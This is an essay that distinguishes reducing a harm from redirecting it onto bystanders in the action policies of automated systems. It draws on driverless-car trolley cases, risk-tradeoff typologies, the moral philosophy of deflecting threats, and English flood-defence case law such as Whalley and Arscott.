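# Harm redirection and harm mitigation in the action policies of AI systems

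## Reducing a harm and moving it

Harm mitigation and harm redirection are two ways of protecting people from a danger that is already on its way. Mitigation makes the harm smaller, while redirection spares the people in danger by letting the harm fall on others who were safe. The difference matters in practice because automated systems now respond to many dangers before any person can step in. Cars plan evasive manoeuvres, security software cuts off attackers, platforms remove posts and exchanges halt trading. No single literature covers both. Philosophers write about deflecting a threat, regulators about risk transfer, criminologists about displacement and financial lawyers about allocating losses, and these terms do not always mean the same thing.

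A driverless car comes round a bend, and two pedestrians, A and B, are in the road, too close for it to stop. It can brake as hard as its tyres allow and hit them at a lower speed, or it can swerve onto the pavement, where a third pedestrian, C, is walking. Philosophers have published many variants. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, quotes one by Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids in which a truck veers towards a car with five people inside, and the car can save them only by mounting the pavement and killing an elderly pedestrian. Davnall thinks most such cases misdescribe driving. When only one vehicle is involved, a swerve sharp enough to miss somebody inside the stopping distance risks a skid and uses grip that the brakes need, so braking in a straight line is always less risky. That may well be right about cars, but the case is still useful because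 it separates reducing a harm from moving it to someone else, which real responses tend to combine.

The moving car is a threat in motion, which is a process that will harm someone unless something changes it. The baseline is what would happen to each person if the system did not take the action being judged. Here, the car would continue and hit A and B. They are affected parties because they face a substantial share of the harm in the baseline, while C is an unaffected party because C faces little or none of it. Braking is mitigation because it reduces the harm to affected parties and adds none to unaffected ones. Swerving is redirection because it reduces the harm to A and B by directing the same threat at C.

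An action can also hurt people without steering the original threat at them. Displacement is harm that reaches previously unaffected parties because other people respond to the action by going elsewhere, as when a company blocks a gang of extortionists and the gang turns to the firm next door. New harm comes from a source that the action creates. Wiener gives police chases as an example in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, a 1998 article on protective measures that injure. California's police began 8,074 chases in 1994, and the resulting crashes killed 12 bystanders.

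Aggravation occurs when an action meant to help leaves somebody already affected worse off. Medicine has the best data on it. Wiener cites a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State, which found that care itself had caused an injury in 3.7% of hospitalisations and that 14% of those injuries were fatal. The study needed trained reviewers to identify these injuries, because a patient who declines after treatment may simply have been very ill, and aggravation cannot be distinguished from bad luck without a baseline.

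### A worked example

Risk analysts calculate expected harm by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, for an expected harm of one life. Suppose a death counts as 1, and A and B each have a 60% chance of dying if the car keeps going and a 30% chance if it brakes. If the car swerves, it misses A and B but gives C a 40% chance of dying.

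| Response | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (the car runs on) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Swerving has the lowest total but is still redirection. A policy that minimises the total will choose it, even though C was safe beforehand. If the car had better brakes, so that braking yielded 0.2, 0.2 and 0, both responses would total 0.4. The same policy would then have no reason to prefer either, although braking leaves C alone and swerving puts all of the remaining danger on C. The total omits who gains and who loses, so a measure that distinguishes the two responses has to keep gains and losses separate, as the transfer ratio does by dividing harm added by harm removed.

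The amount of harm the swerve removes depends on the baseline. Compared with a car that keeps going, the swerve removes 1.2 expected deaths and adds 0.4. Compared with a car that brakes, it removes only 0.6 and still adds 0.4, so it is much less attractive, though the label is the same. The label also doesn't show that the swerve is wrong. Fewer people die on average when the car swerves, and since Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, philosophers have argued over whether that is reason enough to do it.

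### Graham and Wiener's typology

The closest thing to a standard classification comes from health and environmental regulation. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguish a target risk, which a protective measure aims to reduce, from the countervailing risks that the measure causes. They classify countervailing risks by whether they are of the same type as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. Rascoff and Revesz reprint this classification as a grid in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*.

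| | Same type of risk | Different type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| Different people | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

*What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, explains that an offset undoes part of the reduction in the original risk, as a vaccine would if it occasionally caused the disease it prevents. Treating children's pyjamas with flame retardant was a substitution, because it protected children from fire but raised their risk of some cancers. Recycling lead batteries is a transfer, because it keeps lead away from the general public but exposes the workers and neighbours of the smelters that recover it. Fuel-economy rules cause a transformation when they cut toxic exhaust but lead manufacturers to build cars that protect people less well in a crash.

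Redirection belongs in the transfer cell, but so does most displacement. Lofstedt and Schlag (2016), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, use "risk transfer" for what happens when strict rules in one country push a dirty industry into another with weaker ones. The manufacturers make that move, and the regulator may not have foreseen it. When a car steers at C, the harm follows directly from the car's action. Designers of automated responses need to distinguish the two because predicting displacement requires predicting how other people will behave, while redirection results from what the system itself does.

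The other terms fit the grid less neatly. New harm usually falls under substitution or transformation, but Graham and Wiener classify by outcome rather than by source. Suppose the car brakes so hard that a driver behind runs into it and dies. This is arguably a transfer on their grid, since one road death has replaced another. Classified by source, it is new harm, because no collision threatened that driver until the car braked. Aggravation belongs in the top row, but only when the side effect outweighs the benefit to the same person. Mitigation has no cell because the grid classifies side effects, and a mitigating action may have none.

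Two disputes about this framework also apply to automated systems. Rascoff and Revesz object that it looks only for harmful side effects. Tighter carbon monoxide limits for cars, aimed at air pollution, also reduced deaths from exhaust accidents and suicides, and an analyst looking for countervailing risks would have missed that benefit. Graham and Wiener had mentioned such benefits but expected them to be rarer than side harms. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, argues that a full analysis should count both, which seems right because a response that makes bystanders safer should get credit for it.

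The second dispute is about how many of the textbook examples are real. It is much easier to tell a plausible story in which a protective measure moves a harm than to show that it did. As Lofstedt and Schlag recount it, Hansen and colleagues found too little evidence for the claim that banning asbestos brake linings had raised highway deaths. Graham and Wiener answered that their critics had ignored both a longer discussion in the book and a federal court decision on the point. Wiener had already conceded in 1998 that some claimed tradeoffs were "no doubt exaggerated".

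### An act and a policy

A driver who swerves responds to a single situation, while an automated system follows an action policy, the written or learned rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Davnall, following Nyholm and Smids, places the real decision about how a car will act in a laboratory or design meeting, before the first production car leaves the factory. The law is lenient with a driver who had a second to react, but designers have months to decide, and every car of that design will act on their decision.

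Small shifts in risk also cause casualties when they are repeated often enough. Goodall describes a patent for a car that finds itself between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise net safety, it moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Nobody could object to any one of these adjustments, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. In Goodall's words, the rule "transfers risk from one party to another, without anyone's consent". A rule for choosing which of two motorcyclists to hit has the same effect. If it minimises total harm, it will always select the one wearing a helmet.

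An airbag that fires in the same way whoever is in the seat applies a rule fixed in advance, and that rule can save some people and kill others. By early 1997, according to figures that Wiener takes from the US road safety regulator, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or roughly 79 saved for each one killed. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, a ratio of about five to one, with the deaths concentrated in one group. The remedy that Wiener describes in 2020 was to seat children in the back and to build airbags that adjust to the occupant. Graham and Wiener call this kind of change a "risk-superior" move because it lowers both the risk from crashes and the risk from airbags.

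Redirection can also look better as a policy than it does in a single case. If chance reassigned the three pedestrians' places before every incident, each person's expected harm would be 0.4 if cars continued on course, 0.2 if they braked and about 0.13 if they swerved. All three, including whoever turned out to be C, would have reason to want cars that swerve. But this argument depends on places being assigned at random, and they seldom are. People who drive small cars tend to keep driving them, and someone who stays on the pavement gains little from a rule that protects people in the road.

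There is some reason to expect the losses to fall on people with little say. Graham and Wiener attribute this to "omitted voice", meaning that a regulator hears from the organised group that wants a risk removed but seldom from the scattered people who will bear it instead. Rascoff and Revesz doubt that this explains much in regulation, where opposing groups usually fight over each rule. They also object that the theory never specifies which groups would try to push risks onto others. Their doubt applies less to design meetings, which opposing groups have no right to attend.

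Rules for automated vehicles have begun to address how harm is distributed as well as how much there is in total. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* quotes the German ethics code, which makes licensing depend on the promise of at least a reduction in harm. A European Commission expert group went further in its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, by asking how the remaining crashes will be distributed among road users. The group treats the swerve-or-stay dilemma as a limit case of that question and recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than under conventional driving. This amounts to a baseline for policies, set separately for each group. A fleet could halve road deaths and still fall short of that baseline if it put pedestrians at more risk than human drivers do.

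Whether a policy appears to reduce harm or move it can depend on the policy it is compared with. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compares three planners over 2,000 scenarios: an ethical one that weighs everyone's risk, a selfish one that minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignores risk. Compared with the standard planner, both of the others made every group of road users safer. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one moved risk from vulnerable road users to the car, though it reduced the risk to vulnerable users by more than it raised the risk to the car.

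### Hard cases

Hardly anyone has a baseline of exactly zero. Cars do sometimes mount pavements, so C might start at 0.02, and in a crowded street the line between "little" and "substantial" risk is a matter of choice. An action that raises somebody's risk from 0.2 to 0.5 while helping others is redirection if 0.2 counts as little and aggravation if it does not. The groups can also overlap. Rascoff and Revesz point out that in the fuel-economy example, the people who breathe the exhaust and the people in the crashes may largely be the same.

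The system may also create the threat itself. The bystander in the trolley problem comes across a tram that is already out of control, whereas a driverless car is itself the dangerous vehicle. Davnall identifies the car's own momentum as the main source of risk. This complicates the choice of baseline. If the comparison is with a street that has no car in it, A and B start with no risk from it, and even perfect braking leaves them worse off. Setting the baseline at the moment of choice avoids that result and allows braking to count as mitigation, but it leaves open whether the car should have been going so fast. Whoever set the speed can still be criticized for it, however well the car brakes.

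Finally, one action may both reduce a harm and move it. Goodall points out that a real car has options between the two extremes, such as swerving part of the way in the hope that the pedestrian moves. Suppose the car brakes and steers slightly towards the pavement, leaving A and B at 0.2 each and C at 0.1. Compared with the baseline, this removes 0.8 from A and B together and adds 0.1 to C. Braking alone would have removed 0.6 and added nothing to C. The steering therefore removed a further 0.2 and added all of C's 0.1, so it moved more harm relative to what it removed than the combined figures suggest.

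## When a threat may be turned onto someone else

Many philosophers who write about the trolley problem think a person may sometimes turn a threat away from a larger group and onto a smaller one. They disagree mostly about when and why this is permissible.

In Foot's original case, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between a track with five people on it and a side track with one. Foot thought it permissible to steer towards the one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts that she compared the driver with a judge who can save five people from a riot only by framing and killing an innocent man. The judge would also be sacrificing one life to save five, but Foot thought he would be acting wrongly.

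The doctrine of double effect seems to explain the difference, but Foot rejected this explanation. The doctrine forbids intending a death, even as a means to something better, but allows a good result to outweigh a death that the agent only foresees. The judge needs the innocent man to die, while the driver would be glad if the person on the side track escaped. Foot's objection was a case in which a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. No one intends the sixth patient's death, yet making the gas still seems wrong.

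Foot's own answer is that people have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to help them, and that the negative duty is stricter. The judge and the hospital have to choose between killing one person and failing to save five, so the negative duty takes priority. The driver will kill somebody whichever way the tram goes, so he should kill one person rather than five.

This fits a driverless car quite well, since the car itself is the threat, but it fits some other automated systems badly. For example, a filter that blocks an attack on a network did not launch the attack, so Foot's account would give it much less freedom to redirect it.

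Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver, who has fainted, with a bystander standing next to the switch. If she does nothing, she kills nobody and merely lets five people die, so on Foot's account she must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought she was permitted to throw it. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, changes the driver's options instead. He can stop the tram only by pressing a button that tips a heavy man off a bridge and into its path. He still has to kill either five people or one, but pressing the button seems to Kamm as wrong as cutting up a healthy patient to share his organs among five dying ones. Foot's account therefore wrongly forbids the bystander to throw the switch and wrongly allows the driver to press the button.

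### Acting on the threat or on a person

Thomson had already suggested a different test in a 1976 paper. An American president learns that a Russian atom bomb is on its way to New York and that he can save the city only by deflecting the bomb onto Worcester. In a second version, he cannot deflect it, but he can drop an American bomb on Worcester, and the blast will destroy the Russian one. The people of Worcester die either way, yet most readers accept the deflection and reject the bombing. Thomson's explanation was that the first president acts on the threat, while the second acts on people. The bombing therefore counts as new harm rather than redirection.

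In *Trolley Cases and Being “in the Realm”*, Barnwell (2010) objects with a case adapted from the philosopher Peter Unger. Someone throws a switch that sends a second empty trolley into a runaway one. Both derail, roll down a hill and kill a man asleep in his hammock. The person who throws the switch acts on the sleeper no more directly than the bystander acts on the worker on the side track, but Unger reported that most people thought throwing the switch was wrong.

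Barnwell proposes instead that every threat has "normal tipping points", where it could as easily go one way as the other, and that a threat may be moved only among people it could still reach at such a point. A fork in the track is a normal tipping point, but a garden at the bottom of a hill is not. The proposal depends heavily on what counts as "normal". Barnwell counts the deflection of a missile as normal because missile warfare involves it, which comes close to deriving the rule from the verdict it is meant to support. Still, the idea captures something about the pedestrian on the pavement that is missing from the numbers, since a car does not normally turn onto a pavement the way a tram turns at a fork.

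### The distributive exemption

By 1985 Thomson had a more exact proposal. She started from the view that rights "trump" utilities, a phrase she took from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, so saving more people is not enough to justify killing someone. She made an exception, the "distributive exemption", for a harm that will fall on somebody whatever the agent does. The agent may make it fall on fewer people if the thing that threatens the many itself comes to threaten the few, and if the means of bringing this about do not infringe any serious right of those few people.

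Two hospital cases isolate the condition about the threat. In the first, five patients are lying under a ceiling that is about to collapse. The staff can pump up a support, but the pump will release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. Thomson thought it clear that they may not do this, because the ceiling threatens the five and a different threat, the fumes, would kill the one. In the second case, the heating system of the building next door is already leaking lethal fumes, which are drifting towards a room of five patients. The staff may deflect them towards a room with one. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, but redirecting an existing threat is easier to defend than creating a new one.

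The condition about means rules out shoving a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, even if a bystander has no other way to stop it. The same trolley would kill him, so this too is redirection, but everyone Thomson asked said it was wrong. Her explanation is that shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley does not in itself violate the rights of the worker on the side track, who would have no complaint if it somehow missed him. Wobbling the handrail so that the man falls is no better than shoving him, since the means include everything the agent has to bring about for the trolley to threaten him.

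Minor rights matter less, and Thomson agrees, with some hesitation, that the bystander may cross the worker's land without permission if she has to do so to reach the switch. A promise can be more serious. In another version, the side track has been out of use for ten years, and the mayor has put picnic tables on it and guaranteed that no trolley will ever come that way. A convalescent is having lunch there when the mayor finds himself beside the switch. Thomson thought he clearly may not throw it, though to her surprise some people disagreed. A pedestrian on a pavement has something like the mayor's guarantee, and so would have a stronger complaint than a worker on a live track.

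The loop case has caused the most argument. In it, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still reach them if the body of the one did not stop it. The bystander therefore needs the worker to be there, just as the surgeon needs the healthy patient. Thomson doubted that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference, and she concluded that the bystander may still throw the switch. If she is right, a ban on using someone as a means cannot explain why the surgeon must not operate.

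Thomson thought that the bystander may well wrong the worker by making him die for a rescue he never volunteered for, even though the exemption permits it. She also thought that the bystander was permitted to do nothing. She admitted that she did "not find it clear why there should be an exemption", but it seemed plausible to her because it sorted the cases correctly. This is a weakness for anyone applying the exemption to new cases, where there may be no settled verdict to check it against.

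### Thomson's change of mind

In 2008 Thomson withdrew her view that the bystander may turn the trolley onto one worker to save five. She added a third option, in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto herself. Thomson argued that someone who wants to do a good deed must not impose the harm it requires on another person when she could bear it herself. The bystander has no duty to give up her life, so if she would rather live, she should let the five die. The same holds without the third option, because she would still be imposing a harm that she would not accept for herself. The worker has no duty to be an altruist either, and has not agreed to become one. Thomson still allowed the driver to steer towards the one worker, because otherwise he would kill five.

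Kamm replies that people may often impose burdens on others that they would not volunteer to bear themselves. A government may conscript somebody who had no duty to enlist. A rescuer with one spare life preserver may throw it to five swimmers instead of one, even though he need not have given up his own. The bystander also does not ask the worker to sacrifice himself, since the worker may resist, even by sending the trolley back. Kamm adds that if a driver may kill one person whenever he would otherwise kill five, he may press the button that tips a man off a bridge, yet pressing it seems wrong.

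Thomson compared the bystander with someone who steals a wallet to give the money to charity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fitzpatrick further replies that stealing is wrong except in exceptional cases, and that the trolley is an exceptional case. The article *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also concludes that Thomson's later view is mistaken.

These replies weaken Thomson's general principle about imposing burdens on others more than they show that the bystander may kill, because neither conscripting a soldier nor failing to throw someone a life preserver is killing. If Thomson's later view is right, what an automated system may do depends on whether it would otherwise be the killer. A car that would otherwise kill someone could then be allowed to redirect a danger when a system that is only a bystander would not be.

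### How the harm comes about

Kamm thinks that the driver and the bystander may both turn the trolley, but that neither may topple the man. She attributes the difference to how the rescue and the harm are connected. In her view, the five's being free of the trolley consists in its going elsewhere, so their safety is not a separate, later effect of the turn. She calls their safety the "noncausal flip side" of the turn. The harm to the one then follows from something that already amounts to saving the five.

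Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm rules out using a second trolley to knock the first one off course if the second kills somebody on the way. Roughly, the principle allows a lesser harm to result from the greater good itself, or from a means that constitutes that good. It does not allow something that only causes the good to produce the harm directly, or to produce it as a further step towards the good. The second trolley's movement only causes the rescue, and it kills directly.

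This principle permits some acts that Thomson's exemption does not. Suppose that the five are sitting on a giant turntable, and a bystander can swing them out of the trolley's way. When they land on safe ground, they will loosen rocks that will kill another person. The rocks are a new threat, but Kamm thinks that the bystander may turn the table. Thomson's two conditions from 1985 would have ruled this out, because the trolley never threatens that person. Thomson's 1985 verdicts and Kamm's do not match the categories.

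| Case | What kills the one | Category | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley at a switch | The same trolley | Redirection | Permissible |
| Deflecting fumes that are already drifting | The same fumes | Redirection | Permissible |
| Pushing a man off the footbridge | The same trolley | Redirection | Wrong |
| Releasing fumes to hold up a ceiling | Fumes from the pump | New harm | Wrong |
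| Stopping the trolley with a second one | The second trolley | New harm | Wrong |
| Swinging the five clear on a turntable | Falling rocks | New harm | Permissible |

The principle draws very fine distinctions in the loop case. Kamm permits the turn there because the worker's body only blocks a danger that the turn itself created. She contrasts this with a case in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the turned trolley will push someone into the tractor's path, stopping it. She suggests that turning is wrong in this case because the person's body would remove a danger that existed independently of the turn. But turning seems permissible again if the trolley kills a bystander and also presses a switch that stops the tractor. Kamm concedes that her stated principle gives the wrong answer here, because the five are still in danger from the tractor when the trolley turns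 away from them.

In the permissible cases, one person takes the place of others in facing harm, which Kamm calls substitution. In the impermissible cases, the agent subordinates that person to the others by treating him as a tool or by giving his safety less weight than the use of some device. Even when substitution is permissible, the victim is free to resist it. This is a problem for automated defences, because two systems could each be entitled to send the same threat back to the other.

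### Stepping aside

All of these agents are safe themselves. Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen's 1988 article *Ducking Harm* compares two people who are in danger, one who ducks when another person is standing behind and one who uses another person as a shield. Kamm works through similar cases in which a trolley is heading for a man with five people standing behind him. She thinks he may duck or run, knowing that the trolley will kill them, because he has no duty to stay there as their protection. He may also hold up a shield, even if the trolley will bounce off it towards five people. But he may not topple five others into its path or stop it with a bomb that kills them. She leaves open whether he may simply push the trolley towards five people.

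If the man ducks, one person lives and five die, so the transfer ratio is five. The ratio is the same if he pushes the trolley at the five people. A measure of who gained and who lost cannot distinguish ducking from pushing, though many people would judge them very differently.

The answer also depends on whom the agent is working for. Kamm allows a friend or bodyguard to do some things for the man that he could do for himself. An impartial bystander may do less for him. She may pull him out from between the trolley and the five, because she need not leave him there just because he is useful as a barrier. But she should not give him a shield that will send the trolley into five people he was not protecting. A security product that guards one customer looks more like the bodyguard, and a traffic controller looks more like the impartial bystander. But the bodyguard's extra freedom comes from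 the idea that people may give special weight to their own lives and the lives of those close to them. It is not obvious that a company gains that freedom by selling protection to thousands of customers.

### Doing harm or allowing it

If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, it matters a good deal whether redirecting a threat counts as doing or allowing. In her later work, Foot traced each harm to a sequence of events. An agent does the harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows the harm by failing to stop the sequence or removing an obstacle in its way. The bystander who redirects the trolley did not start it, so she might seem to be allowing harm.

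A case in Woollard's *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) suggests otherwise. A rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork. One branch is empty and somebody is trapped in the other. Jones reaches through a hole and pushes the rock towards the trapped person, who dies. Jones did not set the rock rolling, and it might have gone that way anyway, but he has plainly done harm. Woollard explains that Jones's push is part of the sequence that leads to the death. The same is true when someone turns a trolley onto someone else.

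Legal and philosophical accounts of this differ. Stelzig, in *Deontology, Governmental Action, and the Distributive Exemption*, suggests that diverting an unstoppable threat is more like stopping it incompletely than like running somebody over. Thomson, who defended the bystander, never doubted that she kills the worker. Saying that the trolley killed him may comfort her, but it is hard to reconcile with the case of Jones and his rock.

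Derek Parfit had argued that the direction in which a threat is already heading gives no reason to leave it alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm replied in 2020 with a case that has five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, the bystander could toss a coin to decide whether to throw the switch, but it seems clear that she must not throw it. So the difference between killing and letting die still counts in cases where an agent may redirect a threat, and redirection needs a gain to justify it. A vehicle should therefore brake rather than swerve when both would leave equal expected harm.

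Withdrawing protection is harder to classify. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a later survey by Woollard, discusses two cases from Jeff McMahan in which a firefighter has put out a net to catch someone jumping from a burning building. An enemy of the jumper who removes the net does harm, but a firefighter who moves it to catch two other people merely allows the jumper to die. Woollard tentatively suggests that removing a barrier counts as doing harm when the barrier is in use and does not belong to the agent. On this view, a company that moves its own spare capacity from one client to two others is allowing harm, although it may be breaking a contract.

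### Whether only the totals count

Consequentialists judge an act only by its results, so for them none of these distinctions matters in itself. The right choice is whichever leaves the least harm, and redirection needs no special permission. Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, criticises the opposing view for making permissibility depend so much on how the switches are arranged. Suppose a bystander has turned a trolley from five people towards three, and a second switch farther on could send it towards one. Kamm had written that the bystander may not use the second switch, because no single redirection could have taken the trolley from the five to the one. Everyone Norcross asked disagreed with Kamm. He also asks what would happen if someone tied the two levers together, so that one pull worked both. The line between one redirection and two is even less clear in software, where a planner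 can issue a whole sequence of moves as one decision.

Norcross aims another case at the simpler rule against using people as a means. A missile can save a great many people from a meteor, but the launch room holds two scientists, one dead and slumped in front of the launch button, the other unconscious. A general can throw in a grenade that will push the dead scientist onto the button but kill the unconscious one. That death is only a side effect, so the rule seems to permit throwing the grenade. But if a safety device blocks the launch while anyone in the room is alive, the death becomes a means, and the same act becomes wrong under the rule. Norcross cannot see how the wiring of a button could matter so much morally. He calls giving it such weight "fetishizing" causal processes, though he admits he has no conclusive argument against doing so.

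Kamm defends the constraints by arguing that they express a person's status as someone who is not simply available for the benefit of others. Norcross answers that even in the ordinary trolley case, the worker's death is acceptable only because it benefits the five. His objection has some force against the finer distinctions, and the double switch in particular makes Kamm's principle look arbitrary. But the objection is much weaker against the broad contrast between turning a trolley and cutting up a patient. If only total benefit and harm matter, the surgeon should go ahead when the operation would stay secret and do no damage to trust in hospitals, and few people are willing to accept that.

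### How steady the judgements are

All of these arguments rely on verdicts about cases, and some of the verdicts move when the presentation changes. Unger devised a case with four options. A trolley is heading for six people, and a bystander can

- do nothing;
- turn it towards three people;
- stop it with another trolley, killing that trolley's two passengers;
- stop it by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path.

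Norcross tried this on several of his classes. He showed all four options to a random half of the students, and between 75 and 85 per cent of them said that using the large man was at least permissible. He showed the other half only the first and last options. In all but one class, between 65 and 75 per cent of this half said that the bystander must do nothing, and in the remaining class a slight majority accepted using the man. Yet the students in both halves said that the presence of the middle options made no moral difference.

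The order of the cases also affects people's answers. When Norcross described the trolley before the surgeon, more than 95 per cent of students accepted turning the trolley and about 85 per cent rejected the operation. When he reversed the order, more students rejected the operation and a much smaller majority accepted turning the trolley. These are classroom polls by a teacher with a position to defend, and he gives no class sizes, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the direction of the shifts is harder to dismiss. A designer who surveys the public about swerving could get quite different answers by adding an option or changing the order of the questions.

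The psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich tested something closer to Thomson's 1976 proposal in two experiments published in 2007. People were more willing to sacrifice fewer lives to save more when the intervention changed the path of the threat than when it changed the path of the victims. This supports Thomson's description of how people judge but does not settle whether they are right to judge that way, and Norcross would say they are not.

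### From a switch to a public policy

Unlike a bystander who throws one switch, a government sets rules that will harm people it has never met. In 1998, Stelzig asked how a state that may not sacrifice individuals can adopt such rules. Twenty-four workers had died building New York's new water tunnel, and he thought it reasonable to expect 42 more deaths before it was finished. In his view, the city could limit what it spent on each worker's safety and keep digging. But if a cave-in trapped one worker, the city would have to stop any digging that put her life at substantial risk, almost regardless of the cost.

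Part of the difference is that the trapped worker is a particular person, while nobody knows in advance which workers will die. An automated system doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the designer who writes a swerving rule does not know who will be on the pavement, but the car may detect that person when it applies the rule.

Stelzig argues that the distributive exemption covers nearly all legitimate government action. In his version, it applies only when harm is inevitable and the intervention diverts an existing threat instead of creating one, results in less harm, and is the least harmful diversion available. Many small dangers can together count as one threat, as when villagers divert a rockslide made up of separate stones. In the state's case, he compares unrestrained human passion to the runaway trolley and criminal law to a barrier that channels it. Executing a random citizen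 to frighten the others would create a new threat, but punishing people who break known rules would not. If he is right, officials may set most policies by weighing consequences, even if individuals may not act that way.

His conditions make a useful checklist, but his own examples do not clearly meet them. The tunnel threatened nobody until the city began to dig it, so its workers' deaths look like new harm. Innocent people whom the courts convict by mistake are an even harder case, because they did not run into the barrier and the state itself created the prison that holds them.

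Thomson's 1990 book offers another basis, which Stelzig also discusses. As in the argument about pedestrians whose places are assigned by chance, each of the six people is five times as likely to be among the five as to be the one, so all of them would gain from a rule of turning trolleys. Stelzig objects that the same reasoning might also support a rule that permits pushing one person into danger to save several. Large people can be used to stop trolleys, but thin people can be used to plug leaks in dikes, so everybody might gain from that rule too.

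Another of his reasons for letting the state weigh consequences is that it exists solely for the benefit of its citizens, who also bear its burdens. A carmaker or a security firm is different because it may protect its customers while strangers bear the harm.

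## How law separates self-protection from passing danger on

Courts have long dealt with people who protect themselves in ways that harm others, most often in disputes about floodwater. In 1741, judges ruled that an owner could lawfully fence a riverbank even if the fence sent all the overflow onto a neighbour's land, though later decisions limited this freedom.

### Keeping water out and passing it on

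In *R v Commissioners of Sewers for the Levels of Pagham* (1828), the commissioners had built groynes and other works along their stretch of coast, which made the sea wash with greater force onto the land next door. The neighbour went to court and lost. Lord Tenterden laid down what lawyers call the common enemy rule, under which each owner may build the defences his land needs and leave others "to protect themselves against the common enemy" (quoted in Deka Chambers' *Property Damage Briefing*, 2017).

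In *Whalley v Lancs and Yorks Railway Co* (1884), water from heavy rain had already collected against a railway embankment and endangered it, so the company cut trenches through the bank. The water ran onto Whalley's lower land on the far side and did more damage there than it would otherwise have done. A jury found that the trenches were reasonably necessary to protect the railway and that the company had not been negligent, but the court still held the company liable. Whalley's side had argued that defending property against a common enemy, as in *Pagham* and *Nield* (1874), was very different from "a right to pass such enemy on". The court agreed that the company had no right to save its property by moving the misfortune onto Whalley's.

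The court compared what happened with what would have happened if the company had left the water alone. The water would have seeped through the embankment, and even if all of it had reached Whalley's land, it would not have caused the same injury. The court therefore considered how fast the water would have flowed as well as where it would have gone.

Keeping water out also moves harm. The commissioners' groynes made the sea rougher for their neighbour, just as the trenches made the flood worse for Whalley. The law therefore allows some redirection but not all, depending on when the owner acts and how the water travels. Indian courts have drawn a similar line. A judgment on Indian Kanoon, a case-law database, cites an 1894 Madras decision for the difference between guarding against an expected flood and diverting one that has come.

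One possible defence of this line is that a neighbour has time to respond to a sea wall by building another, but can't prepare for a trench that a railway cuts during a flood. But the freedom to build a wall is little help to someone who can't afford one. Sutherland and Radley-Gardner, in *When nature attacks*, a summary of a 2024 lecture, call a system that depends on landowners' own resources "obviously unsatisfactory".

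Landowners beside rivers have less freedom to keep floodwater out than landowners on the coast. *On Flooding and Abstraction* (Ollech, 2016) describes an 1832 case in which landowners had raised banks along the Mersey. In floods, the confined river pushed against an aqueduct and damaged it. The judge said that they could raise their banks only if they did not injure other people's property. In an 1828 case, Lord Lyndhurst said that an owner could not build a mound that threw ordinary floodwater onto the opposite bank, because a river's usual flood channel is part of its course. He did not address extraordinary floods, but in *Gerrard v Crowe* (1921) the Privy Council said that an owner who sees one coming may fence it off even if a neighbour suffers.

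Ollech suggests that foreseeability explains the difference, since people should be responsible for floods they could have expected. If so, the freedom to turn away extraordinary floods may shrink as such floods become more common. He counts six high-profile floods in the Severn catchment between 1998 and 2007.

### The rule after *Arscott*

The leading modern decision is *Arscott and others v Coal Authority and Another* (2004). In the early 1970s, the authority used colliery spoil to raise some land near the River Taff by 10 to 12 feet so that it would be dry enough for recreation. Floodwater had previously spread over this land, and at the nearby houses only the gardens got wet. On a night of exceptional rain, the river overflowed again and flooded 32 homes, some of them uninsured, to a depth of about a metre.

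The Court of Appeal dismissed their claims. Lord Justice Laws accepted that owners may protect themselves against incursions by the common enemy. But he said that an owner may not "export" to a neighbour an incursion that has already occurred or is "about to happen". Estates Gazette's report of the case lists two limits, both of which the authority had respected. An owner may not alter an established watercourse, and may not send water onto a neighbour's land if that water is already on the owner's land or would come there anyway.

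The residents would have lost even without the common enemy rule, because the court accepted that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the flooding when the authority raised the land. The experts who later traced the cause relied largely on computer models that did not exist in the 1970s. According to Deka Chambers, Lord Justice Laws made clear that the rule applies even when an owner can foresee the damage. But the outcome did not depend on that point, so *Arscott* is a weaker precedent for an owner who knows exactly whose house will flood.

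The phrase "about to happen" is awkward for automated defences, which usually act when a danger is imminent. *Gerrard v Crowe* allows an owner to turn away a flood he sees coming, while Laws forbids an owner to export one that is about to arrive. The two statements are consistent only if fencing a flood off counts as keeping it out rather than exporting it. The legal outcome therefore depends heavily on how the defence works.

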